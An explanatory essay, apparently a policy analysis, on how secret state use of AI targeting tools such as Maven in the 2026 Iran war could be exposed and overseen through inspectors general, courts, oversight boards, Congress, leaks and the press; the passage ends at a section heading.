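# How secret state uses of AI in targeting could be found out and overseen

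## What there is to find out, and what keeps it secret

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to help choose what to attack. Software picks vehicles out of drone video, translates intercepted messages, proposes targets, ranks them by priority and suggests which aircraft or missile should hit them. In the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military used AI this way on a larger scale than in any of its earlier wars. Officials talk freely about how fast the software is, but say far less about whether a program proposed the target of a particular strike, or how long a person looked at the proposal before approving it. Governments classify most of that information, so legislators, judges, reporters and the families of the dead often cannot tell how the software is used, let alone whether its use follows any rules.

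### From sensor to strike

The *targeting cycle* is the series of steps that starts with collecting intelligence, continues with finding, checking and approving a target, and ends with the strike and an assessment of it. Soldiers often call it the kill chain. AI has been used at almost every step, mostly to save time. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence writes in *What is the kill chain* that AI mainly shortens each step and doesn't replace any of them.

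At the collection step, there is more material than analysts can look through. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. So computer-vision models search the footage and mark what looks like a truck or a launcher, while language models translate and sort intercepted text. A mistake at this step can determine what happens in all the later ones. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, follows a fictional strike in which a machine translation renders a text message as "launching soon". The duty translator is away, the analyst does not speak the dialect,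 and an emergency procedure starts because of those two words.

Finding a target means judging whether a detected object, such as a truck, is worth attacking. Software now does some of this too. On the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting platform, commanders can generate lists of targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance, as Klare describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

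Somebody then has to check whether the target is what it seems, who else is nearby, and whether the force may lawfully hit it. Palantir, the company that builds Maven, has demonstrated a tool that searches documents and other unstructured material for signs of civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. There is less evidence that AI is used in legal review. *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, relays reports that in Iran the Pentagon used AI even to evaluate whether strikes were legal. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that AI agents were giving "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". But those agents run on GenAI.mil, a general platform with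 1.2 million users, and he did not say that they review strikes. It is not publicly known whether AI wrote the first draft of any lawyer's opinion on a real target.

Officially, a person still approves strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Before a strike, software proposes aircraft or launchers and helps the user compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Afterwards, Klare writes, the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

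### Software that advises and weapons that fire

*Decision-support systems*, which find, rank or recommend targets for a person to approve, do almost everything in that sequence. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and strikes a target by itself. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, define decision support by what the software does with information, from taking in data of all kinds to automating some of the steps that carry out a decision. They count Maven, Ukraine's Delta, and Israel's Gospel and Lavender as decision-support systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) divides these systems into those that process intelligence and those that nominate targets, because the two raise different problems.

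Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, note that scholars have written little about decision support compared with autonomous weapons. Yet decision support is harder to detect from outside. An autonomous weapon has a manufacturer and a test range, and an investigator may be able to photograph pieces of it in the crater. When an officer bombs a building because a program recommended it, the bomb is the same one the officer would have dropped on an informant's tip, so its remains don't reveal the program's role.

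The rules also differ between autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets. The Brennan Center explains that a Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review whether autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Software that only recommends targets does not fire, and a government that uses it can truthfully say that a human made the decision.

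That answer covers a wide range of practice. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, published a history of the American programme, *Project Maven*, in March 2026. She told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the people building the platform counted six points in the decision loop at which a human was present. At the time of her reporting, in 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing humans at three of the six, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, cites an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A general who had used Maven to help Ukraine agreed with Manson that it was a weapons system, although on paper it still only advises.

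### Maven

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a narrow experiment. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted computer vision to review the footage first. The team deployed its algorithms in Somalia by the end of that year, but the special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. The operators later used them again with help from a contractor, though by Kraus's account the detections were still wrong more than half the time. Google, an early partner, let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018, and Palantir took over the part that soldiers look at, which became the Maven Smart System. From here on, "Maven" means that system, and "Project Maven" means the wider project, which also covers the recognition algorithms.

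The operator sees a map, which Manson described on Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) as "Google Earth for war", with white dots that give each object's coordinates, elevation, identity and whether it is friend or foe. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. On live video, yellow boxes mark the objects that computer vision has detected. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a detected target, compares the aircraft or launchers that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program. Stanley has said the same job used to take eight or nine programs.

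Since late 2024 the platform has also included language models, at first Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can use them to ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a conversation with Bateman, Manson said that in Iran the language models sped up the work that leads to a decision but did not find targets in imagery. Public debate tends to miss that saying the military used Claude to bomb Iran and saying it used computer vision are claims about different steps.

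Maven has spread quickly. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025, and Stanley put the number at over 50,000 a year later. By September 2026 a Pentagon official put it above 100,000, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). NATO bought a version in 2025. Poland signed a contract in November 2026, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026).

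Iran is where the large numbers come from. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Stanley testified in May 2026 that Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets" and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". (A sworn declaration of his in a court case, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, speaks of 2,000 targets in 96 hours.)

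These figures are good evidence that the platform was central to the campaign, but poor evidence of what the AI did in it. They count targets struck, and no official has published how many of the 13,000 a program nominated, how many planners had chosen long before the war, and how many went through Maven only because everything did by then. Manson herself cautions that the first day's thousand may not be due to AI. Besides the famous speed-up, Stanley's statement includes a second, from "weeks to hours", for synchronising targeting across the region. The two presumably describe different processes, but he defined neither, and he was asking Congress for "significant" investment at the time.

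### What would count as finding out

In October 2019 US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American cameras were pointed at the compound. Project Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm labourers on their way home from an olive press and blew the right arm off a third man, Barakat. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi's investigation for Airwars and the news site The Intercept, recounts that AI's role became public only with Manson's book, more than six years after the raid.

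The case helps to keep apart three things that people tend to run together.

- *Exposure* is the public learning that a secret practice exists. Manson's book achieved that for the Baghdadi raid.
- *Oversight* is continuing review by a body with the power to demand answers or changes. A book has no such power, however good it is.
- *Verification* is checking a specific claim about AI use against evidence that the claimant does not fully control. Manson worked from hundreds of interviews. Any official record of what the software detected, and when, is in the military's hands.

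It also matters what exactly one is trying to learn. "Did they use AI?" is the question that makes headlines, and it is the least informative of the four that an outsider needs to ask about a strike:

1. Did anyone use AI?
2. At which step of the targeting cycle?
3. What checking did people do?
4. Did the AI change what the force struck?

A government's first answer about its use of AI in a strike can reveal very little. Suppose a missile hits a van outside a warehouse at night and kills the driver and a passer-by. Some weeks later, the defence ministry concedes that AI tools "supported the operation".

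The ministry's sentence is true whichever part of the operation AI supported. A month earlier, a language model may have translated the phone call that put the warehouse on a watch list. Or, that same night, computer vision may have picked out the van, a ranking program may have moved it from fortieth place to second, and another program may have proposed the drone.

Suppose a leak establishes that the van was the target. The analyst on shift may have spent an hour on the detection, checked a second camera and called a colleague who knew the street, or may have had ninety seconds, seen a yellow box around a vehicle and clicked. Either review would leave a record that a human approved the target, but the hurried one invites *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

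Even if all of that came out, including the ninety seconds, it would not prove that the software changed anything. An informant may have named the same van that afternoon, and then the missile would have come regardless. But if the month-old translation was wrong, and the warehouse was suspect only because of it, then the most basic tool in the chain caused the whole strike. To say whether AI made a difference, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and no file records the latter. At most, a record can show what else pointed to the van and in what order the evidence arrived. One strike also cannot reveal an effect of volume, where the software produces so many targets that nobody can spend an hour on any of them.

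More is known about the Baghdadi raid than about most real cases. Someone used AI at the finding step to spot a vehicle that human watchers had missed, so it probably changed what the helicopters hit. We don't know what the commander checked before calling them in.

Often it is not even known whether AI was used in a strike. In February 2024 US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described. *The first civilian confirmed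 killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, reports both replies. Airwars staff had read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. If the second reply was honest, the problem is worse than secrecy, because a disclosure order cannot release information that nobody recorded. Manson had heard the opposite, that these platforms tag every piece of data so that everything can be traced afterwards. Both could be true if the tags exist but the people who assess civilian harm never consult them.

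### What keeps the answers hidden

Ordinary *classification* keeps most of this information secret. Officials mark information as secret when they judge that its release would damage national security, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may then see it. The Pentagon classifies Project Maven's budget. Since shortly after the Google protests, it has also kept the project outside reporters' requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone ask for federal records. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes the algorithms aided in Iraq and Syria is also classified. Even Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who had unusually good access and studied Maven directly, write that classification limits their knowledge of the systems now in use.

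Some of this secrecy has an obvious justification. Snow, dense foliage and decoys are known to degrade Maven's recognition, and an enemy who learned exactly how much would buy decoys. That is a much stronger argument for hiding how the detector works and where it fails than for hiding how long an analyst looked at one target two years ago. Classification does not by itself distinguish between the two, and the officials who apply it are free to release only flattering information. They describe speed and scale publicly in speeches and testimony. The 2024 accuracy figures cited by the Brennan Center, about 60 per cent for recognising a tank in good weather and 30 per cent in snow, came from press reports.

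*Compartments* divide the secret further. An agency can restrict a sensitive programme so that even people with a top-secret clearance see nothing of it until someone formally admits them. In targeting, this can split the four answers among people who never share them. For example, an analyst might know where an intercept came from and an engineer might know how often the model errs, while the officer who approves the strike sees only a location on a map.

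*Covert-action rules* hide the government's role in an operation as well as the details. In US law, covert action means operations abroad in which the government does not intend its role to be apparent or acknowledged. The president must approve each one in writing and inform the congressional intelligence committees, or in exceptional cases only a handful of leaders. Officials who may not admit to a strike can hardly discuss the software used in it. The law exempts traditional military activities, including openly acknowledged air campaigns like the one against Iran, but military and covert operations are getting harder to separate. Stanley told Congress about projects for "breaking down barriers between Title 10 and Title 50 data", meaning data held under the parts of the US Code that govern the armed forces and intelligence, respectively. The military may therefore announce a strike that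 relied on sources nobody is allowed to acknowledge.

*Trade secrets* belong to the companies. Palantir and its competitors treat their code and models as property, and the Brennan Center argues that this makes it difficult even for the military to inspect a targeting algorithm for bias. In 2025 the US Army warned that a battlefield communications system from Palantir and Anduril, a maker of military drones, was a "black box" in which it could not tell who had access to what. The Army has apparently since mitigated the problem. Manson also concluded from her reporting that no supplier can see the full use of its own tools on a classified network. So neither the company nor the military can easily check both how a model works and how it was used.

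### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this arrangement the *double black box*. The outer box is the secrecy of national security decisions. Congress has too few staff with the right expertise to examine them closely, and the courts mostly defer to the executive. The inner box is the AI itself, whose users, and often its programmers, cannot follow how it arrived at a recommendation. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that the inner box worsens every existing problem with the outer one. It was already hard to tell whether a secret operation was lawful, and now someone must also work out whether using the particular AI tool was lawful. Blame becomes even harder to assign, because everyone involved in an algorithm's error can point to someone else. Officials could already decline to explain a decision because it was secret,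 and with AI they may be unable to explain it.

Deeks worries that secrecy leads to sloppiness and groupthink even among officials acting in good faith. She considers outsiders with different interests the usual remedy.

The two boxes do not obstruct the four questions equally. The outer box, government secrecy, hides whether anyone used AI, at which step, and how many seconds an analyst spent checking its output. An investigator could settle these from ordinary records of who ran what program and when, without understanding how the model works. The inner box, the model's opacity, matters more for judging whether the analyst's check was any use, because a person who cannot see why the software marked a van can check little beyond the van itself. It also matters more for judging whether the AI changed the outcome. On this reading, much of what people attribute to the mystery of machine learning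 is ordinary secrecy, which governments can lift by choice or be made to lift.

Opinions differ on who could make them. In a March 2026 lecture reported in Handrinos's *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (2026), Deeks pointed out that members of Congress depend on the executive for their information and that courts must wait for someone to bring a case. She also looked to others, including foreign allies, technology companies and the executive's own lawyers. "None of them is perfect, none provides comprehensive oversight", she said, but they can sometimes see what is kept secret. The government's lawyers and the inspectors general, who audit and investigate its agencies, have an advantage over the others on her list because they already work inside the executive.

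## The case for commanders, lawyers and inspectors inside the government

The first argument for keeping control inside the executive is that disclosure can help an enemy evade the software. A program that recognises missile launchers responds to particular features, such as the outline of a launch rail, and an opponent who knows those features can hide them or copy them onto decoys. Software that ranks people has the same weakness. If it treats frequent changes of phone as a sign of militancy, a militant who learns this from a court filing can avoid suspicion by keeping the same phone. One disclosure can also do more damage than it would with human analysts, because every copy of a model makes the same mistakes until someone retrains it.

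Facts that seem harmless alone, such as how long an analyst looked at one target two years ago, can help an enemy who combines them. Someone who collected that figure for several hundred strikes, along with the times the launchers had fired, could estimate how long American targeting usually takes, and therefore how long a launcher crew can safely stay put. Government lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and American judges have often accepted it as a reason to withhold records that look trivial individually.

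Officials have exaggerated this kind of harm before. For years they claimed that Osama bin Laden stopped using his satellite phone because a newspaper mentioned it in August 1998. After President George W. Bush repeated the claim in 2005, Glenn Kessler of The Washington Post pointed out that the press had been reporting on the phone since 1996, and that American cruise missiles had hit bin Laden's camps the day before the 1998 article appeared. The missile strikes are at least as good an explanation for why he stopped using the phone.

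The argument for secrecy still holds for technical details and recent operations, but only as a reason not to tell the public. An inspector with a clearance who reads the logs in a secure room reveals nothing to the enemy. The more strongly people believe in the need for secrecy, the more they should value oversight inside the government. Defenders of the present system reply that several people inside the government already provide it.

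### "Humans make decisions"

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions", and added that AI was "not making lethal decisions". The CNN reporter Lyngaas compared his testimony with what the law requires in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Admiral Cooper had gone a little further in the March message quoted earlier, promising that humans would also decide what not to shoot and when, though he named none of the AI systems involved (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). "Humans are always in the loop in this process", Cooper said at a Pentagon briefing in April (IANS, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*).

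In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, made the most categorical statement about decisions to use a weapon: "There's never a situation where a human's not in the loop." His statement is weaker evidence than Cooper's, because Cooper runs the operations. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs Wittman's committee, told the same reporters that he did not have enough detail to know whether a person always approves strikes.

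If all three are right, every strike has a commander who must answer for it. The law of armed conflict makes commanders responsible for limiting civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use, and a Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". A commander who accepts a bad recommendation therefore can't blame the software. Gary Corn, a former senior lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output in it. This test is sensible and already exists, but applying it requires someone to establish what the AI output was. The law itself also puts no explicit limit on where in the targeting cycle a force may use AI.

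Commanders also get advice from judge advocates, the military's uniformed attorneys, on whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. That advice depends on the information the lawyers receive. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the hypothetical example of a target that is about to move. The software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and supplies a new estimate of the harm to civilians. A commander and a lawyer then weigh the risk of letting the target escape against the danger to people nearby. Both officers exercise judgment, but they base it on the software's estimate, and the lawyer would need another source and some time to test that estimate.

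Lawyers may have little time to review each target. General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said in April 2026 that Central Command had built a system able to attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. A lawyer may have longer than that for each target, because many teams work in parallel and planners prepare some targets months ahead. But nobody has published how many lawyers were on duty in the Iran campaign, or how many targets each saw.

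The record of commanders answering for mistakes is the weakest part of this case. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours, mistook its driver for an Islamic State bomber and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, found no violation of the law, and recommended that someone in the room be assigned to challenge the team's assumptions. The Pentagon punished nobody. As far as anyone has disclosed, humans made all of those decisions and had far more than ninety seconds to make them.

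### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The current version, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Semi-autonomous systems engage only what an operator has selected. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before troops receive them. The officials check the testing, the training and the legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this procedure in cases of urgent military need.

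None of this applies to Maven if Maven is planning software, because the directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways read the directive that way. The House Armed Services Committee apparently sees a gap too, because its version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to write rules for software used in "target development" or "engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

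However, the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes identifying potential targets, "cuing potential targets to operators" and prioritizing selected targets, as long as the operator keeps the decision. These functions sound very much like Maven's. If Maven counts as part of such a system, the Pentagon must test it realistically, review its legality, train its users and make its data sources "auditable by" the relevant personnel. Maven still would not need the senior officials' approval, because semi-autonomous systems are exempt. So on either reading, the directive's strictest procedure does not apply to the software that proposes most of the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should change this and treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

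The exemption applies only if an operator selects an individual target or a specific group, such as one formation of tanks. Under the directive, a whole type of tank does not count as a specific group. A system that followed an officer's order to find and hit every launcher of a certain model, without further approval, would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

Outsiders can do little to check how officials apply these provisions. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the seven years since the policy began. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official replied that he could not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed the review. The directive requires acquisition rules that make officials document why a weapon is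 exempt, so an inspector could ask for those documents, but it does not require officials to publish them.

The executive can also change its own policy at any time. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interpreted the order as implying that he would reassess earlier restraints. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concluded that the Pentagon had apparently dropped the human-judgment requirement. That seems premature, since Lyngaas reported in May that the directive was still in effect. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public.

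The "Accountability" paragraph of Trump's memorandum says that commanders remain responsible at every level, but its obligations concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. It does not mention the people a strike might hit. Another paragraph requires in general terms that AI be reliable and operate within the law.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, is not very worried about the update. He told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Soldiers have a strong incentive to get rid of a weapon that might hit their own side, and this is probably the best reason to have some faith in internal rules. The incentive is weaker when the software mistakes a farm labourer for a fighter, because the force that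 made the mistake is not harmed by it and may never find out.

### What inspectors general have found

Commanders and their lawyers work for the people whose decisions they would have to question. An inspector general is more independent, because the law requires the office to report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. Inspectors general also have better access than any outsider. The Inspector General Act gives the Pentagon's inspector general a right to whatever personnel and materials the office considers necessary, with one large exception. The secretary of defense can stop an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence to protect national security, but must give Congress the reasons.

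Earlier secret programmes show what this access can achieve. In January 2003 John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, began to review the agency's secret interrogations after CIA officials brought him their concerns. His staff watched videotapes of one prisoner's interrogation and compared them with the written logs. They counted 83 applications of the waterboard and found that the tapes did not cover a 21-hour period, which included two more waterboard sessions. Interrogators had used much more water than the Justice Department's lawyers had approved, and one had threatened another prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. No journalist or judge could have made that comparison at the time, and nobody could repeat it after CIA officers destroyed the tapes in 2005.

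Helgerson finished his report in May 2004. The public got a few legible passages in 2008 and a fuller text in August 2009, because the American Civil Liberties Union had sued for them. Until then, only a handful of officials and legislators knew what he had found, and the programme continued.

The 2009 review of warrantless surveillance gives less support to the idea that lawyers keep secret programmes in check. It showed that restricting access to a programme can exclude the officials whose review is supposed to make the secrecy acceptable. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect communications without court orders. The New York Times exposed part of the programme in 2005, and Congress later told five inspectors general to examine it together. They found that the White House had decided who could know about it, and that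 a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, had made the first legal assessment. The department's inspector general called that arrangement "extraordinary and inappropriate". The NSA's own inspector general received clearance for the programme only in August 2002, ten months after it began.

The public version of that review, a few dozen pages long, discussed the part that Bush had already admitted and referred to the rest as "Other Intelligence Activities", which included the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. USA Today had reported in May 2006 that the NSA was collecting the records of tens of millions of Americans, but the government acknowledged this only in 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. The inspectors knew about the collection in 2009, but the law did not allow them to confirm it publicly.

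After the leak, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studied the phone records programme. The board is an independent agency within the executive branch, and its five members may see classified material. Its report was published in January 2014 without a long fight over redactions, and a majority of the board concluded that the programme lacked a sound basis in law. The board also examined what would have happened without the phone records in each of the dozen or so successes the government claimed. In most of them, investigators already had the information or could have obtained it by ordinary means. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

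Whether the tool changed the result is the hardest of the four questions, and a small body with security clearances answered it for a very large secret programme. It could do so partly because officials had committed themselves to a list of cases. No one has published a list of strikes that AI made possible, so a board that wanted to do the same for the 13,000 targets in Iran would first have to get the military to name some of those strikes.

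### A title and a number

Inspectors have examined AI in targeting at least once. On 10 February 2026, less than three weeks before the war with Iran began, the Pentagon's inspector general completed a "Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven". The agency analyses satellite imagery and took over much of Project Maven in 2023, so "Maven" in the title presumably means the recognition algorithms and not Palantir's platform. The evaluation is classified. Its title, number and date appear in a two-page memo, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). (DoW stands for Department of War, a second name that the Defense Department has used since September 2025.)

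The memo announces a check on "open recommendations" from five earlier evaluations, including the one on Maven. The inspectors must therefore have recommended changes in how the department carries out its AI policies and procedures, and the agency had not completed all of them at the end of June, after the largest AI-assisted air campaign in history. Another of the five is a classified evaluation from August 2023 of how the Pentagon's intelligence agencies use human language technology (software that processes speech and text). Some of its recommendations were still open almost three years later.

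An outsider can learn from this only that the agency uses Maven. The full text may contain a good deal about how accurate the algorithms are and how analysts check them, but probably less about what happened before any particular strike, because the agency supplies intelligence and does not approve attacks.

The inspector general can also report publicly. In May 2026 the office released its evaluation of the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, which Congress had required and the department had largely dismantled. The inspectors concluded that the department might be breaking the law. Army Times reported that meetings had stopped and staff had left, although nobody had formally decided to end the programme. The inspectors recommended a plan for complying with the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, disagreed that one was necessary, arguing that the department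 already complied because it had put a senior civilian in charge and still had full-time staff at its civilian protection centre.

The inspectors rejected both claims. They replied that the law gives the official and the centre specific work to do, and that having people in post is not the same as doing it. They asked Colby for a further response within 30 days. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, whose author works for the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, urges Congress to step in because the inspector general can't make Colby comply. An inspector can expose a broken rule and demand an explanation, which is a good part of oversight as defined here, but orders must come from someone else.

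### The dismissals of 2025

Four days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, among them Robert Storch of the Pentagon. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and Trump gave neither. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful, but declined to reinstate the officials. Days after the emails, Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member, too few to open new investigations.

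Inspectors had come under pressure before this. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office, which had been investigating the agency's detention programme. Helgerson kept his job, but inspectors across the government now know that a president can remove them overnight and that they may not be reinstated even if they win in court.

It is less clear how much the dismissals have changed the Pentagon's inspections. The department took almost a year to replace Storch, and the Just Security article reports doubts about the independence of the new inspector general, Platte Moring, who has past ties to the Trump administration. Yet under Moring the office published the civilian harm evaluation it had started on its own initiative under Storch in late 2024, and in it accused Trump's appointees of neglecting a legal duty. The DoW Office of Inspector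 General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) lists 71 oversight reports in six months and says that Moring now leads oversight of a classified overseas operation. If the dismissals have made the inspector general more cautious, that would show first in the inquiries the office decides not to open, which outsiders cannot see.

### Deeks's remedies and Patel's objections

Ashley Deeks, who coined the term "double black box", knows these weaknesses well but still expects a lot from the executive branch, which she considers the only actor to have imposed substantive rules on national security AI so far. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a 2025 review of her book by Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, sets out Deeks's proposals and where they might fail.

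Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about how the military intends to use AI. Officials would explain publicly why they use it in decisions and how they make sure that predictive algorithms comply with international law. They might also describe how they test their data and train users to resist automation bias. They could do all this without discussing a particular strike, so the argument for secrecy mostly doesn't apply. Deeks cites Directive 3000.09 as an example.

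Patel replies that such explanations could be valuable or boilerplate, depending on their detail, and the agencies' habits leave her not optimistic. She makes the same complaint about the directive Deeks uses as an example, which does not define "appropriate" human judgment or identify who would define it, or who would answer for a system that caused unlawful damage. The transparency Deeks describes would also mostly produce descriptions of policy. Someone who wanted to know what happened to the van outside the warehouse would learn how analysts are supposed to check a detection, but not whether the analyst in that case had followed the procedure.

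Deeks also suggests an expert board with access to secrets, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Patel likes this idea, but thinks the existing board would need a much wider mission and far more money. The 2014 study supports Deeks's view of what a board can find out. The removals of 2025 are a serious problem for her proposal, since a new board with the same legal protection could lose its majority in the same way.

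Deeks addresses much of her plan to Congress. She wants a framework statute that would restrict high-risk systems, ban AI from nuclear command and control, and make the executive notify legislators of certain uses, as it does for covert action. Patel doubts that notification fits the technology. A covert operation is a discrete event that the executive can report, whereas software that supports commanders may run continuously and produce thousands of outputs. Congress would have to decide in advance which outputs it wanted to hear about.

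Patel suggests more modest changes. She notes that Congress has required the government to review important secret surveillance rulings for release, and that the published opinions have let outsiders judge programmes that were once secret. Agencies can evidently disclose more than they first claim. She would also protect the internal overseers with minimum staffing levels and direct lines to congressional committees. The agencies' chief AI officers, she notes, currently have to both promote AI and police it.

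Patel had hoped to build on a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. It required agencies to list their high-impact AI systems every year, and their AI oversight officials to write annual reports, with public versions where practicable. She also wanted unclassified summaries of the lists. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum in June 2026 with one of his own. In it, he orders a new governance policy with reporting requirements and asks officials to follow, "to the extent appropriate", the rules for civilian agencies, which publish inventories of their AI systems. A classified annex covers sensitive matters.

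## The case for insiders and the press

CIA officials brought Helgerson the concerns that led to his interrogation review, and the government acknowledged its bulk collection of phone records only after Snowden leaked the proof. People who put their hopes in insiders generalise from cases like these. They reason that a secret programme needs staff, that some of them will come to think it is wrong, and that sooner or later one of them will tell somebody. Insiders also know best how people do the work on an ordinary night, such as how long an analyst looked at the van outside the warehouse, which written policy rarely records.

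### A word on a routing slip

The first of the famous American disclosures came from burglars. On 8 March 1971 antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took its files. Protesters had long suspected the bureau of spying on them but had only rumours. The files revealed so much because the FBI of that time "committed almost everything to paper", as the journalist Seth Rosenfeld put it at an event reported by KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. The burglars sent copies to three newspapers and two members of Congress, according to MuckRock's *Remembering the burglary that broke COINTELPRO*, and The Washington Post published first.

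At first, everyone missed the most important word in the stolen documents, "COINTELPRO". In March 1972 Carl Stern, who covered the Justice Department for NBC, saw one of the documents in a Senate committee's office. Its routing slip had the phrase "COINTELPRO—New Left" on it, as Eddington, a surveillance researcher at the Cato Institute, recounts. Stern asked what it meant, and nobody would tell him. That September the FBI wrote to him that it was a sensitive operation, now discontinued, and that saying more would harm national security, according to NBC News' *NBC Reporter Recalls Exposing FBI Spying*.

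Stern sued under the Freedom of Information Act. He won in *Stern v. Richardson* (1973) and received the first four pages that December. COINTELPRO turned out to be a set of programmes for disrupting political groups, and the papers Stern later obtained helped to expose the bureau's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021).

Stern's broadcast came almost 33 months after the burglary. The stolen page gave him a name to ask about, but the government explained the name only after a judge forced it to. A reporter who came across the name of an unknown targeting program today would find it harder to get an explanation, since the Pentagon exempts Project Maven from public records requests.

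### What talking sources knew, and what Snowden carried out

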